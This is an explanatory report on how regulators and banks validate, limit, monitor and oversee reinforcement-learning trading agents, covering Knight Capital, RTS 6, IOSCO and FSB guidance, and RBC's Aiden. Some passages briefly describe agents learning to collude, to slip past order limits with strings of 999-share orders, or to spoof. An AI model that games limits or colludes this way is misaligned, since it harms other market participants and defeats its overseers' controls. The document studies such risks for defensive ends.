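A bank that uses a Q-network can at least check the Q-values. It could collect 5,000 decisions to wait that each had an expected cost of 1.6 ticks and see whether the actual cost averaged close to 1.6. But an agent could pass this back-test and still choose badly. The critic in the broker game predicted future reward well, but its predictions couldn't be used to pick the better of two nearby trading rates.

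The bank could test whether the agent makes good choices by randomly assigning orders to the agent or to its old execution algorithm and comparing the costs. Suppose the cost of an order has a standard deviation of 20 basis points. With 3,200 orders in each group, the standard error of the difference in average cost is 20 × √(2/3,200) = 0.5 basis points, so a difference of 1 basis point would be twice the standard error. A busy trading desk could collect that many orders. The result would apply to conditions during the test, and very few of the orders would come from days like a market crash.

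Ongoing monitoring is the easiest requirement to meet. The bank can track costs, how often the agent sells or waits, and whether the inputs stay within the range seen in training. Validation is harder because the model keeps changing. If a full validation takes three months, the bank will have retrained the agent three times before the validators finish. The bank could freeze the policy, but the policy might then go out of date. Alternatively, the validators could approve the retraining procedure and a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with updates.

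Effective challenge also works differently for the agent than for a default model, where an expert can say that a particular assumption is wrong. The expert can dispute the agent's reward, simulator or choice of tests, but not the reasoning behind the policy's actions, because nobody has written it down. The expert can still ask the developers to show that the agent beats a simple rule, and to explain why the bank shouldn't use the rule instead. Traders who work with the agent are less able to challenge it. Under SR 11-7, staff who used a model were supposed to be able to question its assumptions when the results didn't make sense. But a trader who watches the agent wait while the price falls can't tell whether it made a mistake or a good decision that turned out badly.

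Supervisors also expect a bank to consider how its models affect each other. A bank that runs several execution agents can test them together for learned collusion, but it could fully meet this expectation and still miss collusion between its agents and another bank's.

An agent is harder for a bank to understand if the supplier won't share the code or the training data. Under SR 26-2, the bank is still expected to understand the model's design, data and performance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output). The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter. If a bank doesn't fully understand a third-party model, it must not consider the model fit for purpose.

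### The Financial Stability Institute's proposal

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper because they thought such guidelines would be hard for complex AI models to meet. They distinguish explainability, which is about why a model produced an output, from interpretability, which is about how its inner workings produced it. Regulators often confuse the two. The US standards agency NIST uses the words the other way round, so a bank and a supervisor could agree that a model must be explainable but mean different things.

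They give several reasons why the requirements are hard to meet:

- A deep neural network has thousands of parameters or more that interact, so nobody can conclusively trace an output to combinations of inputs.
- Post-hoc explanations can be inaccurate, can change sharply after a small change in the inputs, and can be plausible but misleading. There is no accepted measure of whether one is correct.
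- A board, a customer and a supervisor need different explanations, but most guidelines don't distinguish between them.
- Guidelines set out procedures for changing a model without making clear what counts as a change in an AI model that keeps updating.
- Suppliers may refuse to reveal how their models work.

Risk ratings make the problem worse. Supervisors expect closer checks on riskier models, and a model that is hard to explain is likely to get a high risk rating if the bank uses it for something important. The models least able to meet the explainability requirements therefore face the strictest version of them. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary on the paper, concludes that applying the requirements strictly would in effect ban the most advanced models.

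Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't propose dropping the requirement. They would start by having developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. Their more controversial suggestion is a waiver. A supervisor could allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models, the shortfall is limited, and the risk of the particular use is acceptable. In return, the bank would need safeguards, which could include:

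- frequent tests, some of them by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stronger data controls and human oversight
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions
- for the most important uses, readiness to stop using the model as soon as a serious flaw appears.

Few RL trading agents would qualify for the waiver on the published evidence, because the broker networks, Nasdaq's timer and Zernikov's hedging agents all failed to beat simpler methods consistently. Markets are so noisy that a bank may find it as hard to prove that an agent is better as to explain its decisions. The proposal also doesn't specify how to measure whether a shortfall in explainability is "limited", and the Swiss commentary is also cautious about that idea.

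### Why capital models are a special case

Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Some already use machine learning for this, including the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. They consider these models trickier than others, and suggest allowing complex ones only for certain kinds of risk and exposure, or applying a stricter output floor to their results.

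An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Suppose a bank's assets have a risk-weighted value of €100 million under the standard method and €50 million under the bank's model. The floor in Basel III, the international capital standard, is 72.5% once fully phased in, so the bank would have to use €72.5 million. If complex AI models had a floor of 85%, it would have to use €85 million. With a capital requirement of 8%, the bank would then hold €6.8 million instead of €5.8 million. The 85% is only an illustration, since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't propose a number.

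Like the limits on Nasdaq's timer, the floor restricts the damage a wrong model can do, even if nobody understands the model. It also reduces the benefit of an accurate model, which weakens the bank's incentive to develop one.

Such a limit is useful for capital models because they are hard to judge by their results. Banks hold capital for severe losses, which happen rarely. A model could forecast defaults accurately through ten good years and still badly underestimate them in a recession. A bank has few recessions to test its model against, whereas the execution desk can collect thousands of comparable orders.

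### What firms told the Bank of England

Some firms want supervisors to go further. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings in late 2025, one each with smaller and UK-focused banks, the largest global banks, and insurers. Several participants said the traditional approach to validation wouldn't be sustainable as generative and agentic AI spread. The Bank summarises their view as being that the emphasis on how a model's inner workings turn inputs into outputs "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex models. Several suggested putting more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the wider system can do.

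This is evidence of what firms find difficult, but it doesn't establish what is safe. The Bank doesn't name the participants or say how many shared the view, and firms have an interest in cheaper validation. The participants also weren't asking the Bank to withdraw SS1/23. Several praised it as pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Their complaint was partly about how banks' own risk teams apply the principles, since some of the caution came from wanting to be able to show full compliance.

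Their main examples also differed from an execution agent. A language model that answers staff questions can produce almost any text, whereas an execution agent chooses among a limited set of orders and has measurable costs. Testing results instead of inner workings should therefore be easier for the execution agent than for the systems that prompted the complaint.

### The case against relaxing the requirement

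Good results show that a model worked in the conditions in which it has been used. People need some understanding of how it works to judge what it will do in other conditions. For example, someone with a short formula like the one Zernikov extracted for 2016 could have found the weakness behind his agents' 2022 failure before it caused losses. A simulator can create unfamiliar conditions, but its designers have to think of them first and model other traders' reactions correctly.

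Some proposed safeguards also depend on the understanding they are meant to replace. A person overseeing a model can intervene usefully only if they can recognise a bad decision. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables doubted that having a person approve or check decisions would remain workable with agentic AI. When an execution agent acts every few seconds, there is no time for a person to review each decision. The overseer would have to watch totals such as cost and quantity sold, and would notice a problem only after it had affected many orders.

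Stopping a model can cause harm too. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a warning from some members of the group, which advises the Bank of England, that shutting down a faulty system with a kill switch might also block payments. A bank that stops an execution agent halfway through a large sale still has to sell the remaining shares. It needs a simple replacement ready, and if that replacement is nearly as good as the agent, the bank has less reason to use the agent at all.

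A waiver for models with good test results would also give banks less reason to look for readable models that perform just as well, which Cynthia Rudin argued they should do. A bank would probably run those tests itself, and if a developer tries 50 versions and reports the best one, its result will often look superior by luck. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the view of the Canadian supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models aren't always more accurate.

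The US agencies have already loosened the rules in one respect by leaving out the newest systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argued that this left banks to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. The OCC has since given examiners its framework, but it adds no new requirements, so examiners have little to enforce.

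These objections are strongest when failures are rare, large and hard to reverse, as with capital models. They are weaker for an agent that makes many small decisions within strict limits, because the bank can measure the average result and cap the loss. Even then, the bank should know which conditions it hasn't tested and switch to a simpler method when they occur.

### Lending decisions need individual reasons

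A person refused a loan has a different claim to an explanation from a client whose shares sold at a slightly worse price. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders since the 1970s to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and it has no exception for complex models. A lender must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

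If a lender requires a score of 640 and an applicant scores 610, the lender has to say what lowered the score, such as high debt or a short credit history. The applicant can then correct an error in the records, pay off a loan, or notice that the stated reason doesn't fit the facts and might conceal discrimination.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that telling ordinary people what would have changed the decision may be more useful to them than a technical explanation. If lower debt would have added 35 points and a longer history 20, the lender could say that lower debt alone would have been enough. But the short history also lowered the score, and may be one of the main reasons that the law requires the lender to give. A lender that reports only the easiest change therefore may not meet its legal duty.

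An explanation method needs to be right for each refused applicant. If it identifies the right reasons for 95% of them, one in 20 still gets a wrong explanation and may pay off the wrong debt. Different ways of calculating Shapley values can also divide influence differently between related inputs, so two methods could give the same applicant different reasons. The OCC's examiners judge a system's explainability partly by whether its outputs can be traced to reasons good enough for these notices. Legal 500 reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of its four risk tiers.

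An execution agent carries out a sale the client has already decided to make, so it doesn't accept or refuse anyone. The client can judge how well it does this by its average cost over thousands of orders. A mortgage applicant, however, has only one decision to ask about, and the lender's average accuracy doesn't explain it. An execution client may still want to know why one large order went badly, and a supervisor may need to investigate suspected manipulation. Both can start with the records and a replay of the agent's decisions.

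The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. Lenders and their suppliers will have duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. When a decision significantly affects someone, the Act also lets them obtain an explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them. The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027.

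EU data protection law already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading, so the duties that apply to a bank's credit-scoring model would not apply to its trade-execution agent, even if both used the same kind of neural network.

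## Trading rules that limit what an algorithm can do

Algorithmic trading had its own rules before the AI Act. They mostly limit what an algorithm can send to the market, and most of these limits work whether or not anyone understands the algorithm.

In the EU, investment firms that trade with algorithms must follow Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow the SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, which also covers orders that customers send through them. RTS 6 calls for a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work. Neither rule requires a firm to explain why an algorithm chose a particular order.

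### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program was an order router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It followed written rules and had learned nothing. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, gives the sequence:

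1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter told the function to stop once a customer's order was complete.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which now had nothing to stop it.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
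4. On 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails at 8:01 a.m. that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.
5. Seven servers handled the day's orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and went on trading for customers whose orders were already complete.
6. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg as well.

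In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

Investigators could explain every step afterwards because people had written the code and could read it. Knight's staff had the same code but couldn't find the cause in time, and their attempted repair made things worse. Readable code therefore doesn't prevent damage that happens before staff can diagnose the problem.

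A control could have stopped the router without anyone diagnosing the fault. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that pace would have passed the limit in less than a second, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

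### Testing before use

Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm before using it, and again before any substantial update. The tests have to show that it doesn't behave in unintended ways and that it keeps working in stressed markets. Someone designated by senior management then authorises its use, and the firm sets limits in advance on its orders, its positions and the number of securities it trades.

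For a learned agent, these tests should catch gross errors, such as a policy that trades wildly because its reward has the wrong sign. They will miss failures in conditions the testers didn't think of, and behaviour that depends on other firms' agents, such as learned collusion.

It's less clear when a firm has to repeat the tests. Retraining can change any of an agent's decisions without changing the code, so a firm might claim that it hasn't made a substantial update. It's safer to treat any change to the weights as a substantial update and repeat the tests.

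Knight's new code worked on seven servers, so it would probably have passed testing. The mistake was in the installation. A learned agent could fail in the same way if one server kept running last month's weights. Studying the new policy would not reveal this error, but an automatic check that every server holds the same file would.

### Limits on prices, sizes and positions

RTS 6 requires firms to block orders that are too large or priced too far from the market, and to cap the number of messages an algorithm sends. It also requires a throttle that disables a system after a set number of repeated executions, until a staff member switches it back on. The US rule sets similar limits on individual orders and on orders over a short period. It also requires brokers to block orders that appear to be duplicates or would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold.

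These limits are especially useful against distribution shift because they work no matter what has gone wrong inside the agent. If an agent normally sells 500 shares at a time and a market crash leads it to offer 500,000, a maximum order size blocks the order.

Limits on individual orders aren't enough, though. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so an ordinary size limit wouldn't have blocked them. Knight had a price limit, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 orders had. Stopping the router would have required a limit on a total, such as the firm's position or the number of repeated trades.

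Some harmful conduct stays within every limit. An execution agent that accepts one tick too little on each sale never breaches a price limit, and a spoofing agent can place and cancel orders of ordinary size. The colluding speculators that Dou and colleagues simulated did harm by trading less than competing speculators would, so no upper limit on trading could have caught them.

A learned agent may also adapt to the limits. If its simulator rejects orders above 1,000 shares, training will favour whatever earns the most under that rule, which might be a rapid series of 999-share orders. A firm can check for this by recording how often the agent's orders come close to a limit, and by changing the limit in the simulator to see whether the order sizes change too.

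### Monitoring

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk-control function to monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Five seconds is quick for a person, but Knight's position grew by an average of $12 million every five seconds.

Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened. It sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it had come from because the account held positions from several sources.

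Monitoring should catch a learned agent that suddenly trades ten times as much as usual or stops trading altogether. It's much less likely to catch a small loss on every order, because each day's results look normal.

RTS 6 also requires automated surveillance for market manipulation. This control is best suited to detecting harmful conduct made up of permitted orders, such as spoofing, because it can examine the whole sequence of orders. Like Byrd's spoofing detector, though, it may miss a pattern it wasn't built to find. It is also poorly suited to detecting collusion, because a firm can see little of what its competitors' agents are doing.

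### Kill switches

RTS 6 requires firms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders on any or all exchanges. This kill switch works equally well whether the algorithm is a formula or a neural network, as long as the switch is separate from the algorithm and doesn't rely on its output.

Somebody still has to decide to use a kill switch. Knight had no procedures telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for markets regulators, advises firms to test their kill switches, give them back-up capabilities and make sure they can use them, according to Debevoise's *Three Takeaways from the IOSCO Report to Securities Regulators on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

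An automatic trigger is faster than a person but produces false alarms. Suppose a firm stops any agent whose daily result is more than three standard deviations below its average. If results follow a normal distribution, an agent will be stopped by chance about once in 740 trading days. A firm with 200 independent agents would therefore have a false alarm roughly every four days. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent, because extreme losses are more common in markets than the normal distribution implies.

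A kill switch also leaves existing positions in place, so Knight would still have had to sell or buy back whatever it had accumulated by the time it stopped. It also can't help with harm that nobody has noticed, which includes most of the slow losses and the collusion.

### Yearly reviews

Both rules require a review at least once a year. Under RTS 6, the firm assesses its own systems and controls, and senior management approves the resulting report. Under the US rule, the chief executive must certify that the broker's controls comply.

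In its reviews, Knight mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders too.

An agent that gets new weights every week will go through about 52 versions a year, so a yearly review can't approve each one. It is better suited to finding problems that take months to show up. A year of orders may be enough to show that an agent costs slightly more than a simple formula, a difference no daily alert would pick up. The reviewer can also check how often each limit blocked the agent and whether anyone investigated.

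### IOSCO's toolkit

In May 2026, IOSCO published its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*, non-binding guidance for supervisors that applies to every type of AI, from older machine learning to AI agents. According to Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*, supervisors can judge a system's risk by its nature and complexity, how closely people oversee it, and the harm it could do to clients, the firm and the market.

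IOSCO gives two warnings about complexity that apply to an RL execution agent. When a system is hard to interpret, it is harder to notice unintended behaviour and to find the root cause of an incident. Systems working on near real-time data may also perform badly when the data differ from the training data.

IOSCO distinguishes four levels of human involvement, which would look like this for an execution agent:

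| Level | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | Recommend only | The trader reads a suggestion and decides what to do |
| Human-in-the-loop | Act if a person approves | The trader releases each order |
| Human-on-the-loop | Act unless a person objects | The agent trades while the trader watches |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Act without a person | The agent trades unattended |

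According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), IOSCO gives supervisors detailed tools, including sample questions for firms, in four areas: record-keeping, disclosure, governance and outside suppliers. Supervisors can request documents and data, inspect firms on site, or survey them about their AI systems. An inventory that listed a learned agent only by model name would be of little use, because an investigator needs to know which version of the weights was running at the time of a trade.

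Supervisors may ask whether a firm is transparent enough with the people affected by its AI. IOSCO also holds firms responsible for their services whether or not they use AI, so a firm can't pass the risk on to clients by telling them that a learned agent handles their orders.

### Why approving each order does little

Human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person approves each decision, is impractical for a fast trading agent, even though it sounds like the safest option. If an agent is working on 100 orders and makes a decision about each one every five seconds, it makes 1,200 decisions a minute. A trader who took three seconds over each could approve 20 a minute, so the firm would need 60 traders, and the order book would have changed by the time they approved a decision. It is impossible for a person to approve each decision of an algorithm that reacts within milliseconds.

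Even with a slower agent, the reviewer would often have no basis for disagreeing. A trader who sees that the agent gives waiting a higher Q-value than selling still can't tell whether the agent is right. Mondaq quotes IOSCO's warning that overseers may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If one decision in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything will still be right 99.9% of the time. A firm could check whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting orders it knows to be wrong.

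Approval makes more sense for rare and large decisions. In a June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested requiring approval for transactions above certain thresholds, according to Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version, published on 15 October, calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person.

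An approval threshold for individual trades can miss large sales by an execution agent, whose job is to split orders. If trades of $1 million or more need approval, an agent that sells $10 million of shares in 1,000 trades of $10,000 will never need it. The firm would have to apply the threshold to the client's whole order, or to the agent's total sales over a period.

The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that firms could treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". It now stresses that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB wants oversight to increase with a system's autonomy and complexity and to reflect how explainable it is. The FSB says firms should choose more explainable systems where appropriate and feasible, or consider controls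 that compensate for limited explainability.

### Keeping a person accountable

A person who can't judge individual orders can still be accountable for the decision to use the agent, the limits on it and the tests it passed. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop.

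One advantage of this approach is that regulators don't have to show that a machine intended anything. No one at Knight meant to buy the shares, but the SEC could still act because the firm's controls were inadequate. It found that Knight had willfully violated the market access rule, which in US securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. A spoofing case against a firm with a learned agent would be much harder, because spoofing law requires intent.

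It is fairer to hold managers responsible for what they control than for every trade, since they may be unable to understand or prevent some trades. This also gives them a reason to refuse to use an agent whose limits nobody can justify.

Accountability can also become a formality. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements, and all nine believed that the firm complied with the rule. By mistake, the certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

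### When many agents react alike

Limits on individual firms don't prevent herding, in which many traders make the same trade at the same time. Suppose ten agents each sell when the price has fallen by 2%, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.5 percentage points. A 2% fall then becomes a 7% fall. If the agents' triggers were spread out at 2%, 4%, 6% and so on, the first sale would take the fall to 2.5% and the selling would stop. In both cases, every agent could be within its own limits, and an auditor who examined only one agent would find the same simple rule, which is to sell once the price has fallen by a set percentage.

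Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank conference in June 2026 that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She said that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original goals. She argued that regulators therefore need to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She also thought that relying on a person in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic.

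Breeden raised questions about possible safeguards, such as whether designers might build public policy goals into what agents try to achieve, and whether the authorities might need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She didn't propose a rule.

The Bank of England was already gathering evidence in April, when Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that Breeden had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank's tests would focus on herding. In June, *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), announced a simulation by the BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The simulation uses language models as portfolio managers and compares them with managers that follow written rules. The researchers control the conditions, so they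 can look for what makes the models' decisions more alike.

The BIS's page on Logos, last updated in June 2026, lists the project as ongoing. Any results may not apply to RL agents that execute orders or make markets, because the project studies how language models divide money between investments. The FSB's October guidance is for individual firms and wouldn't create a market-wide switch.

### The cost of stopping many algorithms at once

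A market-wide switch would work only if someone noticed the problem in time, and only a few authorities told IOSCO that they monitor markets in real time. Whoever used the switch would also need to know which orders to stop. EU rules require firms to flag algorithmic orders, but the flag doesn't show whether the algorithm learned its policy or follows a fixed formula.

If the authorities stopped every algorithm, they would also remove most of the market makers. Suppose there are normally buyers for 10,000 shares at each price, so that a sale of 30,000 shares uses up three price levels. If algorithms placed 80% of those buy orders and all of their orders were withdrawn, there would be buyers for only 2,000 shares at each price, and the same sale would use up 15 levels. A human seller who had no part in the problem would get a far worse price, and prices could fall faster while the authorities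 were trying to stop the fall. Firms whose agents were halfway through hedging a position would also be exposed to the fall.

Existing circuit breakers avoid part of this problem by stopping everyone from trading. For most of the trading day, US exchanges will halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, so nobody has to trade in an emptied order book. The halt depends only on the price, so nobody has to decide which algorithms are at fault. But investors who need to sell during a halt can't, and traders who expect one have a reason to sell before it starts.

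The authorities could instead let agents trade only to reduce their positions. In a sell-off, however, the market makers have probably been buying from everyone else, so this rule would turn them all into sellers. Lowering every agent's maximum order size would slow the selling and keep some buyers in the market, but it would also leave less for others to trade against. Nasdaq's learned timer has a milder safeguard. When prices are unstable, it switches to a fixed 12-millisecond wait, and trading continues. An execution agent could similarly switch to selling at a steady rate. If every firm chose the same fallback, however, they would all sell on the same schedule, so regulators would have to test the fallbacks for herding too.

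## RBC's Aiden and a worked audit

Aiden, the trading agent the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) runs for its clients, does the whole job of an execution algorithm. Unlike Nasdaq with its timer, RBC didn't have to describe Aiden in a public rule filing, so most public information about it comes from the bank's press releases, patent applications and researchers.

### What Aiden does

RBC Capital Markets launched Aiden in October 2020 for trading US and Canadian shares, after developing it with Borealis AI, RBC's research centre (RBC Capital Markets, 2020). The first version tries to match or beat the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of all trades in a share over a period, weighted by the number of shares in each trade. If 100 shares trade at 10.00 and 300 at 10.04, the VWAP is 10.03. A buyer who paid 10.05 would have a slippage, or shortfall against the benchmark,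 of 0.02 per share.

A second version, Aiden Arrival, followed in November 2022, designed to stay close to the price at the moment an order arrives (RBC Capital Markets, 2022). Hilton later announced in *RBC's Aiden VWAP* that the first version had gone live in the UK and Europe. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, a Risk.net article, reports plans to extend the technology to currencies and interest-rate products.

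RBC's *Artificial intelligence* page still presents Aiden as a trading platform, but the name now also covers other products. NVIDIA's *RBC Capital Markets Advances Research and Banking Capabilities With Agentic AI* reports more than 8,000 Aiden users, but it is about language-model tools for research and banking staff, so the figure doesn't show how much trading the agent does.

RBC Borealis' *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution* explains the design. At each step, the agent picks one of several levels of aggressiveness, from cancelling its orders and doing nothing to trading immediately at the other side's price. A separate program turns that level into an order. The state contains several hundred numbers about the market and the agent's own recent behaviour. The agent's network also passes a set of numbers from each step to the next as memory. It produces a probability for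 each level, and the program draws a level at random according to those probabilities. RBC trained the agent with PPO in a simulated market built from historical data.

When RBC launched Aiden, it advertised 32 million calculations per order. That is less computation than it sounds, because a network with 100,000 weights does roughly 100,000 multiplications per decision and would reach 32 million in 320 decisions.

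### The evidence that its decisions are explainable

At the launch, RBC Capital Markets promised "measurable and explainable results". The measurable result it claimed was that Aiden had significantly reduced slippage in the US market under a standardised evaluation. The press release gives neither the size of the reduction nor the details of the evaluation, so an outsider can't check the claim.

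RBC developed a product called Aiden Insights to explain the agent's actions. Basar (2021), in *RBC to Expand AI-Based Trading Platform*, reported that it would be a portal where clients could see explanations in real time. Hilton later called it "an initial version of an explanation system" and described RBC's own staff using it to explain the agent's decisions to clients.

An RBC patent application shows how such a system could work. Hernandez Leal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *System and Method for Facilitating Explainability in Reinforcement Machine Learning*, admit that there is "limited visibility" into how an RL network turns inputs into decisions. They propose a way to find out which inputs mattered:

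1. Store each input the agent receives, together with the action probabilities it produced.
2. Sort the input variables into groups that tend to move together. One example has 229 variables in 29 groups.
3. Take a past decision, replace one group's values with typical ones and run the network again.
4. Measure how far the probabilities move, then repeat this for the other groups.

Say the agent gave a probability of 0.6 to waiting, 0.3 to placing a small order and 0.1 to trading immediately. When an analyst replaces the price inputs, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. One of the proposed measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplies each old probability by the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, and adds up the results:

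0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.28

A group that made no difference would score 0. Because this score measures only the size of the change, Hernandez Leal and colleagues add a score for aggressiveness. If the three actions count as 0, 0.5 and 1, replacing the prices raises the agent's aggressiveness from 0.25 to 0.55, so the real prices had made it less aggressive.

Some explanations make an input seem unimportant only because another input carries the same information. Changing related inputs together avoids this problem, but a memory like Aiden's can bring it back. If prices have been falling for ten minutes, the memory may still hold that trend after the analyst replaces the current prices. The agent would then hardly react, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that prices didn't matter.

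The wording shown to users can also mislead them. The application uses a template to turn an influential group of inputs into a sentence such as "Agent's VWAP slippage is getting worse". The sentence may be true, but it leaves out whether the slippage made the agent trade faster or slower.

The application doesn't mention Aiden and warns that the features it describes aren't necessarily product plans. RBC may well have developed the method with Aiden in mind, since the application covers VWAP trading and lists 229 variables, which fits the "more than 200" inputs that Hilton gives for Aiden. The application is reasonable evidence that RBC can find out which groups of inputs influenced a decision, but not that a client who reads the result could predict what the agent will do next.

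Outsiders can't test that, because they don't have the weights or a full list of the inputs. In his slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Taylor calls Aiden's inputs "core trade secrets" that RBC left out of its patent filings and that even the researchers knew only in part. Taylor worked at Borealis AI for two and a half years and is a named inventor on the explainability application. He says RL solutions are often a black box, and lists marketing and sales among the uses of explanations, along with trust and debugging.

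### A hypothetical agent to audit

An auditor with full access could establish much more. The following audit is hypothetical and does not describe RBC's own controls. A broker has an execution agent, similar in design to Aiden, that chooses between waiting, placing a small order and trading immediately. It works at the pace of Nasdaq's timer, making 780 decisions a day for each of 6,257 symbols, or about 4.88 million in total. The broker retrains the agent every month and gives the auditor its code, logs and simulator.

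### Replaying a decision

The auditor starts by checking whether the broker can reproduce what the agent did. For each decision, this takes the following records:

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the weights, the code that prepares the inputs and the code that writes the orders | A change in any of them can change the order |
| Inputs as the agent received them, with times | The exchange's published data may differ |
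| The network's memory from the previous step | The same inputs with a different memory can give different probabilities |
| The random seed or the number drawn | The probabilities alone don't determine the action |
| Order messages and the exchange's replies | They connect the agent's choice to what happened in the market |
| Limits in force and any action by staff | Either may have changed or blocked the order |

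To identify a version, the broker should store both the file's name and its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anything in the file does. The name alone isn't enough because someone can overwrite the file without renaming it.

Suppose that at 10:31 the agent gave waiting a probability of 0.55, a small order 0.30 and an immediate trade 0.15. The program drew the random number 0.62, which lies between 0.55 and 0.85, so it placed a small order. If it had drawn 0.40, it would have waited. The trade therefore depended partly on chance. Without a record of the draw, the auditor could confirm only that a small order had a 30% chance.

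If the broker didn't store the memory, the auditor has to rerun the client's order from its first decision, and one missing input can make every later result wrong. Storage needs hardly justify such gaps, since 300 four-byte inputs for each of 4.88 million daily decisions take up about 5.9 gigabytes a day, or 1.5 terabytes a year.

The database that Hernandez Leal and colleagues propose would already hold some of these records, because their method also reruns past decisions. The survey *Agentic Trading* recommends making such logs tamper-proof. The auditor should choose which decisions to replay, since the broker could otherwise pick ones it knows will work.

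### Checking the reward

The auditor next recalculates the reward by hand. *Trade Platform with Reinforcement Learning* (Burhani, Mudassir and colleagues, 2019), another RBC patent application, describes a reward that the hypothetical broker could have copied. The program divides the gap between the agent's average price and the market's VWAP by the average spread, then calculates how much this figure changes from one interval to the next. It subtracts the average change, divides by the standard deviation and limits the result to between −1 and 1.

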